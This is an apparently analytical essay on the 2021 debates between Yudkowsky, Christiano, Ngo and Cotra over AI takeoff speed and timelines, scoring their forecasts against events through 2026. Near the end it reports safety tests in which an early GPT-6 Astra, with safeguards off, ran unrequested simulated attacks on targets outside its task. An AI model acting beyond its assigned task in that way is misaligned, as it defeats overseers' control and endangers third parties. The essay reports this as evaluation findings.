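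Just before midnight, Christiano said his main update from the conversation was that Yudkowsky did not really expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a model that earned a lot of money, even if they could do so with one that could end the world. That ruled out the easiest kind of bet, because income had been Christiano's only general way to measure whether people cared about a technology. Yudkowsky added that the decisive AI would also differ in kind from earlier ones, for example by being the first to reach "the real core of generality". Christiano said he thought such models were bonkers and would love to bet on that, but it didn't seem to lead to many different predictions in advance.

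The two men tried again for several hours on 21 September. Christiano offered bets on benchmark scores, wages, the size of industries and the price of computing power, and invited Yudkowsky to name any other quantity. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano would simply extend existing trends, and that he could do as well by asking a superforecaster. Cotra said that if he was so confident that powerful AI was coming soon, there should be some earlier point at which he disagreed with the superforecasters. Yudkowsky offered one weak prediction, that the time AI needs to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating the best humans at it would keep getting shorter, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano was interested, but Yudkowsky feared that they would collect the past data, draw the same line through it, and both claim credit for the result.

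Yudkowsky said, reasonably, that some trends would break upward but he couldn't tell which, so he would need to bet on a portfolio of them. Christiano agreed to bet if Yudkowsky could suggest any way of counting the breaks, but Yudkowsky did not suggest one. He eventually said that learning to beat superforecasters to prove his epistemic virtue was not a good use of his effort. Three months later they agreed to bet on whether an AI would achieve a medal-level result in a mathematics olympiad.

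Christiano's objection exposes a weakness in Yudkowsky's claim to a track record that neither Simplicio raises. The Simplicio in the essay never asks Yudkowsky what he expects. The one in the debate with Ngo cares about advance predictions but complains only that the evidence is obvious. Under questioning, Yudkowsky acknowledged that he could not have said in 2015 that Go would break above its trend. Superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against the champion, Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky had not disagreed. If his theory did not lead him to expect AlphaGo's success, that success is at best weak evidence that the theory predicts better than Christiano's. A reader of the follow-up summarized Christiano's complaint as a demand that Yudkowsky either offer bets on similar events or stop counting AlphaGo in his favor.

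This weakness doesn't count against the threshold model, since a theory can be right about the end and predict little about the years before it. Christiano allowed for this, and said he was fine with a disagreement that led to no different predictions as long as nobody claimed credit for past predictions. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano was on record predicting AlphaGo on the grounds that it was on trend. Christiano offered to search his old comments and pointed to an earlier research paper that, he said, had made the result easy to see coming. The log doesn't show whether he found anything.

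Christiano and Yudkowsky both wanted predictions written down beforehand, and their attempt to score an old forecast shows why. Yudkowsky remembered the roboticist Hans Moravec predicting in 1988 that computers would match the human brain by about 2010, which would make Moravec badly wrong about AI. Christiano remembered the date as 2030. When they looked up the passage, they found that Moravec had given both dates, 2010 for a $10 million supercomputer and 2030 for a $1,000 personal computer.

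### What Cotra clarified

Cotra thought the two men might disagree less about AI technology than they supposed. She recalled Yudkowsky saying that the step from subhuman to superhuman AI could take two hours in the middle of an explosion, or a couple of years if it was more like scaling up AlphaGo. A couple of years was roughly what Christiano believed. Christiano said there was "no way" it would take two hours, since an AI able to transform itself in two hours must come after one that could do it in two years. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but they differed on whether it would come more than two years earlier.

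Christiano imagined a graph showing how long each new AI would need to improve itself, without human help, into something far beyond us. He guessed that the time would halve each year. Cotra asked whether this time was even finite for the systems of 2021. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 would never get there, even with a billion times as long to think as later systems, and Christiano agreed that it would just keep producing web pages. Cotra concluded that both men expected the time to drop from infinity to a finite number. Yudkowsky expected that number to be small, and Christiano expected it to be large and then shrink. Christiano said this was probably their main disagreement.

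Her questions about evolution also brought out a distinction that was unclear in Yudkowsky's comments on the essay. She asked what would change if the step from chimpanzees to humans had come mostly from bigger brains. He said that would be a pretty different world and would affect his views on takeoff. He argued that if size were enough, large dinosaurs or elephants would have become intelligent first, because a bigger brain is a relatively smaller burden for a big animal. Christiano thought size was the main difference between chimpanzees and humans, and that brain growth in birds and primates had been accelerating since long before that step.

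Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued that humans have better mental "algorithms" than dinosaurs, but had not yet argued for a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky apologized for misreading her original question and said his model did not require the second claim in the same way as the first. He still thought there had been many such innovations in the human line, but was less sure of this than of the comparison with dinosaurs. This limits what he can conclude from human evolution, because Christiano's account, in which a long line of gradual improvements ends in a period of rapid scaling, can accommodate better algorithms that evolved long before chimpanzees.

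Christiano moved slightly in the other direction on Go. He first estimated that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was about five years ahead of the earlier rate of progress. Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in handicap stones, which he suspected somebody had chosen in hindsight to make the graph look smooth. Christiano explained that the graph dated from 2014, but when he reworked the numbers he raised his estimate to about ten years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". He did not think this told them much about AI in general, because so few people had worked on Go.

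After failing to agree on a bet, Christiano and Yudkowsky spent the last hour listing what would make each of them think he was in the other's world. They called these worlds the "Paulverse" and the "Eliezerverse".

| Observation | Whose view it would support |
|---|---|
| Tesla prepares to build a factory that can fully copy itself, including its chips and raw materials | Christiano's |
| Single AGI projects cost more than $50 billion | Christiano's, weakly |
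| Total spending approaches $10 trillion | Christiano's, strongly |
| AI looks able to do far more than it is actually doing in the economy | Yudkowsky's |
| The AI industry grows little | Yudkowsky's |
| Performance suddenly rises far above what a model's size would predict | Yudkowsky's |

Christiano and Yudkowsky each mostly named the signs that would count against his own view. Some of the signs are lopsided, though. For example, Christiano remarked that slow growth in AI would be evidence for Yudkowsky, even though Yudkowsky was not predicting it.

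The last topic was what GPT-3 lacked. Christiano did not think it was missing any core of generality, and expected larger versions, with modest adjustments, to "gracefully glide up" to human level and beyond. Yudkowsky expected the next important step to require a large design change. He offered to classify any innovation Christiano named as small or large, and he called most of Christiano's examples large or borderline. Christiano said that by these definitions researchers were already making more than one big change a year. Yudkowsky replied that it was easy to find a big change to try and much harder to find one that worked. He then said he was running out of energy, and they stopped.

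## An invented Open Philanthropy and the real reply (2021)

Cotra, whose questions helped Christiano and Yudkowsky find their main disagreement, wrote a 169-page draft report for Open Philanthropy in 2020. It forecast when somebody would be able to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to make the future qualitatively different from the present. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), she put the probability at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100.

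On 1 December 2021, Yudkowsky (2021) attacked her method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, using an invented dialogue with a character called "OpenPhil". Holden Karnofsky, who led the real Open Philanthropy, replied later that month. Readers can compare what the character says about the report with what Karnofsky said about it.

### How the forecast works

Cotra wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods, and when someone could afford it. Nobody can measure the amount directly, so she made several estimates from biology, called "anchors". One is the computation a human brain does as a person grows up. A much larger one is all the computation nervous systems did during evolution. For this anchor she counted only nematodes, tiny worms, because other animals added too little to matter.

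Cotra gave most of the weight to anchors based on training an artificial neural network as large as a brain. The number of operations this takes is the product of three numbers: the operations needed to run the network for one second, the seconds of experience in each training example, and the number of examples. Yudkowsky quotes her figures as about 10^16 operations per second and 10^13 training examples. The length of an example depends on how far ahead the AI has to learn to plan, and Cotra considered a range from seconds to years. If each example lasts a day, or roughly 10^5 seconds, training takes 10^16 × 10^5 × 10^13 = 10^34 operations.

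GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, as Alexander (2026) notes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, so the target is 10^11 times as large. Reaching it depends on "effective" computation, the amount a developer can buy multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Alexander reports that Cotra expected this to grow about 3.6 times a year. At that rate, somebody should reach the target about twenty years after 2020, since 3.6^20 is roughly 10^11.

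This sketch keeps growth constant for twenty years, although spending cannot keep multiplying forever. Cotra's full model averages over the anchors and assigns a 10% chance that all of them are much too low, and its median falls about twelve years later.

### Moravec, OpenPhil and Humbali

The dialogue opens in 1988 with Moravec, who calculates that the brain does 10^13 operations a second and that supercomputers will match it by about 2010, and concludes that strong AI will arrive around then. "Eliezer", a character with Yudkowsky's 2021 habits of reasoning but no knowledge of events after 1988, tells him that the date depends on three things:

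1. how much computing power is available, which anyone can graph
2. how much people know about building minds
3. how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge

Moravec has a graph only of computing power.

In 2006 a stranger on the Internet claims to have fixed Moravec's mistake by adding up the computation evolution used to produce brains, about 10^43 operations. In 2020 OpenPhil claims to have fixed the stranger's mistake by estimating the computation needed to train a neural network instead. Eliezer thinks they have all made the same mistake. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argues that AI will differ from the brain as much in how it uses computation as in how it uses energy, so the comparison is almost no help in predicting when AGI will arrive. He also cites the writer Charles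 Platt's rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, which the 2020 report's median of 2050 fits exactly.

The fourth character, Humbali, stands for people who keep telling Yudkowsky to be humbler. He argues that Eliezer has concentrated his probability into fewer years than OpenPhil has, so to the extent that Eliezer might be wrong, he should move toward OpenPhil's later date. Eliezer asks about someone whose median is 50,000 years away. That person's probability is spread over even more years, but they are about 99% sure that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand. Humbali admits that this sounds overconfident. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to expect AGI later.

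The refutation is correct, but Humbali is an easy target. Yudkowsky acknowledges this at the very end, when OpenPhil asks whether Eliezer is claiming that the foundation argues like Humbali. Eliezer says "Good heavens, no!" and explains that he recently met one effective altruist who did.

### "There's some justice to that"

OpenPhil is a much better opponent. Eliezer argues that the forecast is predictably too late, because researchers will keep finding ways to build AI with less computation. OpenPhil asks whether the calculation at least gives a rough upper limit on how much computation anyone will need. Eliezer says no, because he doubts that the imagined network would work at all. He suspects that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

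OpenPhil replies that Eliezer can't hold both views. If the imagined network would work, the compute it needs is an upper bound, and any more efficient method can only bring the date forward. If it wouldn't work, the compute actually needed might be higher than the estimate, and Eliezer has no grounds for calling the forecast predictably late. Eliezer answers that "there's some justice to that, now that I've come to write out this part". He revises his opinion to say that the biological estimate provides very little information about dates and that, separately, his own model has AGI arriving sooner.

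Yudkowsky thereby gave up the argument that Cotra's own calculation, properly understood, points to an earlier date, so his shorter forecast rested on a model he had not spelled out. Eliezer later admits that he has never tried to name a median year. He tries to recover the argument by suggesting that the computation actually needed has been falling from evolution's 10^43 operations toward that of a single brain, and will keep falling. But he calls this "nothing but a clever argument" for people who insist on using biology.

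An invented skeptic presses this objection openly in the dialogue. Yudkowsky found the problem because he let OpenPhil remember what Eliezer had said earlier and ask whether it fitted what he was saying now. Alfonso, by contrast, drops his question about the fins. Yudkowsky left the correction where he made it, but most authors would have gone back and fixed the earlier lines, so other dialogues may well have improved their authors' arguments without readers knowing.

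OpenPhil also asks why Eliezer demands bold near-term predictions from people who give a median date, when his own beliefs must imply a median too. Ngo and Christiano had pressed Yudkowsky about predictions in September. Neither of the Simplicios asked him what he expected, not even the one who stood in for Christiano. Yudkowsky may have written a better skeptic because he had just spent weeks arguing with real skeptics.

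At one point Yudkowsky could not write a reply for his OpenPhil character. OpenPhil says its model already allows for better algorithms, which cut the computation needed for a given task by half every two to three years. Eliezer replies that, at this rate, anyone could reproduce the AI of 2021 using methods from 2006 and about fifty times as much computation, which he considers absurd. OpenPhil says that the model fits the past very well, and Eliezer asks how. In place of an answer, Yudkowsky wrote "Eliezer cannot predict what they will say here", which was honest but left the objection unanswered. Eliezer then declares himself unconvinced.

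### Karnofsky answers for himself

Karnofsky (2021) filled about half of *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* with quotations because he was often surprised by how badly people he respected described the work they criticized. His main complaint was that *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives the impression that Cotra expected modern deep learning to produce transformative AI. The essay's OpenPhil character does say that the field has now found the method that will "in all probability" lead to AGI. Cotra had written that her estimate could be useful even if AI came by a very different route, because by the time one route is affordable, somebody may well have taken it or found a cheaper one.

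She had also written that her model estimates when enough computation will be affordable, not when transformative AI will exist. She thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI for a year as close as 2025, since developers might lack the right data or need time to satisfy regulators, and understated it for 2075, because people would probably have found another path by then. OpenPhil never mentions this distinction.

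Karnofsky had already made the argument about upper bounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he presented it as the reason he found the method useful. OpenPhil made the same argument, but only as a question. When Eliezer said the imagined design probably wouldn't work, OpenPhil challenged the inconsistency. Karnofsky disagreed with the claim itself. He thought something not too far from GPT would be a strong contender, especially with decades more research, and that Yudkowsky's "probably false" should be "probably true". OpenPhil's response is better because it forces Eliezer to change his claim without first settling whether large networks will work.

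The invented OpenPhil treats Moravec's forecast as obviously naive and suggests that he was motivated to believe it. Karnofsky said this was not Open Philanthropy's view. He found Moravec's 1988 prediction of strong AI between 2010 and 2020 impressive compared with the view of most people at the time, who thought it was nowhere close. The prediction should look even better to Yudkowsky, who expected strong AI sooner than Karnofsky did. The comparison with Moravec was therefore no insult to Cotra.

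OpenPhil's defense against Platt's rule is that a correct method could also have pointed to 2050. Karnofsky questioned whether the rule was true. He thought a line fitted to past forecasts would put AI more than thirty years away, and noted that his own median was forty years. Matthew Barnett, who had collected such forecasts, fitted the line and agreed with Karnofsky. But when Barnett dropped all predictions later than 2100, a step he admitted was arbitrary, the match with Platt's rule looked respectable and the median forecast was 25 years away.

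In the dialogue, the stranger from 2006 calls the comparison with 20 watts absurd and complains that Eliezer is using it to discredit the stranger's argument. Karnofsky said he would find the comparison interesting if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if it showed insect-like abilities at around an insect's power consumption, and if no better measure were available. He thought computation came close to meeting these conditions.

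Karnofsky claimed little for the report. He said it gave people who expect AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology no reason to change their minds, which is the opposite of what Humbali says. One reader thought he had missed the point, because researchers search for intelligence so differently from evolution that nobody can use the computation one search needs to estimate what the other needs. Karnofsky answered that his argument did not require the two searches to be alike. He guessed that people would need no more computation than evolution used.

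That leaves the two-to-three-year halving time, the number that OpenPhil could not defend. Karnofsky did not defend it either.

### What the readers knew

The highest-rated comment under the dialogue, with 134 points, came from Carl Shulman, who had also taken part in the MIRI conversations. He argued that the computing power available for AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on it has grown by only a few, and that hardware accounts for more of the progress. He concluded that forecasters should consider computation, labor and time together, but give computation the most attention. The OpenPhil character defends the choice of anchor and the width of the estimate but never makes this argument, although the strongest reason for counting operations is that they have explained much of the progress so far.

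Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, doubted Shulman's claim. She asked whether an old chess-playing method could match AlphaGo, or a 1960s-style chatbot could match GPT-3, with any reasonable amount of extra computation. Mark Xu answered that each algorithm improves with more computation only up to a point, and that new algorithms matter largely because they raise that point.

Christiano offered measurements from chess. The program Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. Modern algorithms could have won it with about 50 times less computation, and modern hardware could have won it for far less than a thousandth of the cost, so hardware looks more important for matching that result. Software looks much more important for playing as well as programs did in 2015, because the old programs barely reach that level however much computation they have. Shulman can find support in the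 first comparison, and Eliezer can find it in the second, because his complaint was that old methods could not reproduce new achievements.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had found in September that Moravec's book, which the dialogue cites, has a supercomputer matching the brain's computing power in 2010 and a personal computer doing so in 2030. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had misread Moravec, and that Moravec had meant AI would transform the world between those dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI, passed on a reference to a passage in the book headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. The writer known as Gwern added, mainly about Moravec's later work, that Moravec treated cheap computing power as a precondition for research to get going.

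Yudkowsky knew both dates, but the Moravec in his dialogue predicts only 2010. He suggested in the comments that Moravec might have updated a wrong argument between 1988 and 1998. Christiano called this uncharitable, and Yudkowsky did not answer him there. The date matters because the dialogue treats Moravec's forecast as a failure, and its subtitle calls biological forecasting "The Trick That Never Works". If Moravec meant roughly 2028, nobody could call his forecast wrong in 2021, or now.

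This is probably a hidden weakness in the dialogue's evidence, though not in its main argument. An invented Moravec could defend his calculation, but he could hardly complain that the author had attributed the wrong prediction to him.

Jacob Cannell, another commenter, disputed a claim about biology. Eliezer says that the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than the laws of physics require, and takes this as a sign that evolution designed the brain inefficiently in other ways too. Cannell thought the claim was almost certainly wrong because the brain was already close to the practical limits. A reader defending Yudkowsky replied that a brain could use energy efficiently and still do far more computation than intelligence requires. This reply defends Yudkowsky's conclusion, but not the energy figure he had offered to support it.

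### What happened to the forecast

In his 2026 retrospective, Alexander judged that Cotra had been right about most of what her critics attacked. AI had improved mainly because companies trained it with more computation, and she had roughly foreseen how fast spending would grow and chips would get cheaper. But he thought her median in the 2050s was no longer plausible. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, moved the median only from 2053 to 2043.

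Alexander traced most of the error to the halving time. For a 2025 assessment of Davidson's model, John Crox used data from Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. These data showed algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, where Cotra had expected about 1.3 times. Combined with somewhat faster growth in computation itself, this meant that effective computation grew 10.7 times a year. Applied to the target of 10^34 operations from the earlier sketch, the different rates give these dates:

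| Growth in effective computation | Yearly multiple | Years to grow 10^11 times | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate | 3.6 | about 20 | 2040 |
| Cotra's estimate, with Epoch's figure for algorithms | 8.3 | about 12 | 2032 |
| Epoch's figures throughout | 10.7 | about 11 | 2031 |

Crox's own rerun of the full model gave 2030.

Cotra had relied mostly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. She suspected that progress on such a narrow task would overstate progress toward transformative AI, so she chose a slower rate, and she wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching an old system had become easy. Even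 halving every 16 months would have meant a gain of only 1.7 times a year.

Yudkowsky deserves some credit, because Eliezer had singled out this number as suspiciously adjustable. But he expected it to fail because somebody would discover a different kind of method, and as of February 2026 Alexander did not think anyone had. Alexander gave him more credit for the broader argument that if deep learning was not going to succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then. Deep learning progressed faster than Cotra expected, so her forecast was too late even if no better method had appeared.

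Two other critics anticipated the problem. A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist noted that the elaborate model depended on one or two uncertain numbers, and mentioned the algorithmic forecast almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster. He also objected that Cotra had entered key quantities as single values instead of ranges, which made the model understate the uncertainty in its result.

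Alexander called the corrected forecast prescient, but it only matches what many people now expect. The evidence so far bears only on its growth rates. Until someone builds AGI, nobody can test whether 10^34 operations, or any other anchor, was the right target.

David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422* (2026), questioned Cotra's estimate that AI methods were a few hundred times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Cotra had based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph noted that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, although algorithms changed enormously in that time. Eliezer had complained more generally that biology can't be used to work out how much people know in a given year. But neither OpenPhil nor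 Karnofsky discussed these comparisons, and Alexander asked his readers whether everybody had missed the point.

A critic on LessWrong thought Alexander had been too hard on Yudkowsky. Since 2024, developers have improved AI partly by letting it compute for longer before it answers, and the critic thought this was the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned would upset the calculation. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Another reader answered that extra computing at the time of use soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace larger training runs for long. Alexander had also considered the change and judged it too small to explain much of Cotra's error.

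A commenter on Alexander's post suggested a less technical explanation, close to the one behind Platt's rule. The commenter thought social pressure might have more or less settled on a respectable date beforehand, so that if Cotra had used a faster rate for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else to compensate. The commenter did not accuse her of doing this deliberately. Alexander replied that looking into it had made him less inclined to believe this, because Hernandez and Brown had produced the only suitable study, which left Cotra little freedom to choose another number. The commenter pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five reasons, and none was simply that algorithms were improving faster.

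## The 2021 forecasts checked in 2026

Alfonso, an invented skeptic, doubted that airplanes would climb as high as weather balloons within a century, and his forecast can't be checked. Yudkowsky, Christiano and Ngo made forecasts about the real world in logs timestamped to the minute, and five years later readers can compare many of them with what happened. Only one of these forecasts came with a deadline, a probability from each side and rules for deciding who had won.

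### The olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the "IMO grand challenge", which asks for an AI that wins a gold medal. The forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about an 8% chance by 2025, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano, who had been at the olympiad in 2008, at first thought 2025 was too soon. He then looked up past problems and the scores needed for a medal, and raised his estimate to 8% within the week.

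In February 2022 Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, wrote down two forecasts:

- An AI built before the contest wins gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, within the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this 8%, and after emailing Yudkowsky he recorded him at 16%.
- Such an AI solves the hardest problem in one of those years. Christiano gave this 4%, and Yudkowsky gave no number.

"Hardest" meant problem 6, which is usually the most difficult. Problem 3 would replace it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Christiano wanted the bet to include the hardest problem because a machine might win gold by luck. It had four chances, and in some years most of the problems are easy for computers. He said that a silver or bronze would not surprise him and would earn Yudkowsky no credit.

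People could also bet play money on the outcome. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* includes a comment, evidently by Christiano, that settled the details before the 2025 contest. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language, but only complete proofs would count. A company could grade its own proofs if the grading looked defensible, but it could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one. The commenter acknowledged that Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, which allows more time, and put that version at 10%.

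On 12 July 2025 traders on Manifold gave a gold medal a 45% chance. A week later OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. According to the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked within the contest's time limits, without tools or internet access. OpenAI had not entered the contest, as Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported, and had three former medalists grade the proofs. Google DeepMind had entered, and its model also solved five problems, a result the olympiad's coordinators graded and certified. Christiano confirmed the outcome and the market paid out on yes, according to a later comment under his post.

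Christiano was right about the hardest problem, since neither model solved problem 6. The 2024 result was closer. DeepMind's systems solved four problems that year, enough for a silver medal, including problem 6, which only five contestants had solved. But under Christiano's rule problem 3 was the hardest, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and the systems did not solve problem 3. They were also too slow, needing up to three days for some problems, according to a DeepMind statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

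### What the gold medal was worth

Christiano had said in 2022 that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He did not think the result would be much evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem-proving and there was hardly any trend to extend. He and Yudkowsky had looked for a bet on those larger questions but had not found one.

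The bet gave Yudkowsky what Christiano called one bit of credit. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so a reader should double the odds on Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, the reader should have multiplied the odds on Christiano's view by 92/84, or about 1.1. Three readers who had started with different opinions would have ended up here:

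| Confidence in Yudkowsky's view before | After the gold | If no AI had won gold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 90% | 95% | 89% |

A reader who began undecided would need seven such wins in a row to become 99% sure. The table also overstates the effect, because its figures hold only if the two numbers followed from the two men's whole outlooks. One commenter pointed out that neither had spent much effort on the question, and suggested multiplying the odds by 1.05 instead of 2, which would move the undecided reader from 50% to 51%. Christiano largely agreed, and moved his statement about doubling the weights into a footnote with a warning.

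Yudkowsky also thought a gold medal unlikely, giving it a 16% chance. Another commenter had said 30% on little more than intuition, and by the same arithmetic beat Yudkowsky's forecast by nearly as much as Yudkowsky's beat Christiano's. A third thought that most people working in deep learning would have said more than 16%. So the bet is some evidence that Christiano was too pessimistic about AI mathematics, but only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's theory over ordinary optimism about the field.

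The contest was also unusual. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. A commenter on OpenAI's announcement calculated that problem 3 had only an 8% chance of being as easy as it was. This is close to the lucky year Christiano had worried about, but he had expected a traditional theorem-prover to benefit, and both winners were language models writing ordinary prose.

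Christiano explained that he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew, and that Yudkowsky had picked the estimate he disagreed with most. Before the result, Christiano had also written that public progress in AI mathematics was near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

### Chips, coding assistants and investment

Christiano's forecast about Nvidia turned out badly. In the September 2021 chat that he and Yudkowsky published, he said that Nvidia sold its chips at about ten times what they cost to make and could not keep doing so, because Google was catching up quickly. He compared Nvidia with TSMC, which manufactures the chips. Between then and the end of 2025, Nvidia's share price rose about eightfold and TSMC's about two and a half times. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's sales were still doubling every year (*Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96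 billion and crushes estimates*).

Yudkowsky had asked "Over what timespan?" and Christiano never named one, so a believer in the forecast could still say that the markup will erode eventually. Yudkowsky can't claim the miss as a success, because he made no competing forecast.

Christiano also underestimated the income from coding assistants. He expected Codex to climb quickly to less than $10 million a year and then double annually. If the climb had ended in 2022, income would have been under $80 million in 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its coding assistant Claude Code was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its public release. This one product's rate is more than twelve times the forecast.

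Christiano had said that a big jump in value would surprise him, and that usefulness would rise smoothly, with the size of each step depending on when companies chose to release something. Coding models may have improved gradually but become worth paying for rather suddenly, in which case he was right about the technology but not about the income. Yudkowsky had said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product like Codex. But stagnation would not have surprised him either, and when he suggested that he might win if the income looked "jumpier", he asked how they would measure that, which they never settled.

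Christiano did better on investment. He imagined companies putting trillions of dollars into AI, mostly in the hope of future profit, and Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep AI from earning enough to attract such sums. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' spending at $410 billion in 2025. Their total for the two years will exceed $1.1 trillion if they carry out their plans. Some of that money pays for ordinary cloud computing, and Christiano was counting research and development as well as buildings and chips. Even so, spending on this scale is hard to reconcile with a model in which bureaucracy holds investment back.

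### AI that does AI research

In the same chat, Christiano forecast that AI would be "automating AI R&D gradually, before the end of the world". Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of the research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, and so doesn't happen, though he did not want to be very definite before he understood the phrase. He also said it would not surprise him if somebody built a weird, powerful prototype without having used earlier versions to automate large parts of AI research.

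Large parts of that research now involve AI. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September 2026 the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Both sets of figures are Anthropic's own, and it used its own models to make the ratings for the second.

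The first half of Christiano's forecast has therefore come true at at least one leading company. AI is doing a good deal of AI research there, and humanity has survived. A rise in share from under 1% to 26% in six months is gradual compared with Yudkowsky's hour or month, but not compared with change in most industries.

Christiano's real test was also stricter. He wanted to know when AI would double the overall speed of progress, counting every practical delay. Yudkowsky asked what anybody would put on the vertical axis of a graph of that progress. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computation needed for a given task falls, and Yudkowsky replied that this would be cool to measure but not obviously relevant. The share of code that an AI writes doesn't measure the overall speed of progress either, because a company can automate most of its coding and still have to wait for experiments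 to finish.

### Scaling and GPT-6

In the first debate that Ngo and Yudkowsky published, Yudkowsky said his "current suspicion" was that "Stack More Layers alone", meaning just making the same kind of network bigger, would not lead to a GPT-6 that is a true AGI. His reason was that GPT-3 was not "agentic", in Ngo's sense, because its training had not reached sufficiently deep ways of solving problems.

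OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On one setup, the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzle environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

But Yudkowsky's forecast does not depend on that verdict, because developers did not rely on scaling alone. OpenAI credited its 2025 olympiad result to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful work, and to letting the model compute for longer before it answers. Nobody has shown what a GPT-6 built only by stacking layers would have been like. If these additions count as a change in kind, Yudkowsky was right that something had to change. Christiano had expected bigger models "with modest adjustments" to be enough, and he could count the same additions as modest. The two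 men disagreed in 2021 about which innovations are large, so the evidence of 2026 doesn't settle their dispute.

### Mathematics without agency

Ngo thought AI could become superhuman at mathematics while remaining poor at pursuing aims over long periods. DeepMind's 2024 olympiad entry was roughly that kind of system. It consisted of two specialized programs, and people first had to translate the problems into formal language. A year later DeepMind replaced it with a single general model that read the problems in English. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI also said its model was not built for the olympiad.

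The specialist route may still work, but it has not produced the strongest results. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that Epoch AI maintains. Astra then solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved. The best score on an earlier version of the tier was about 5% in July 2025.

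Astra also showed an ability to act when the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version with its safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, it carried out a simulated attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Ngo hoped for a superb AI mathematician that lacked this sort of ability, but developers are building the two abilities together.

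Judging by task length, too, AI was not obviously further ahead in mathematics than in longer practical work in the summer of 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that a model can complete half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, though a later correction may lower the figure by up to a fifth. An OpenAI researcher estimated that an olympiad problem takes top contestants about 100 minutes.

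*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) reports that by spring 2026 a model called Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that length. Both measures are now too limited to show how large any gap is.

There is still some evidence for a gap. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. A system that can finish the hardest mathematics tests but needs help with an afternoon's work is at least somewhat like the one Ngo imagined. But he hoped for a long period in which people could use such systems safely, and the two abilities have risen together in five years of data.

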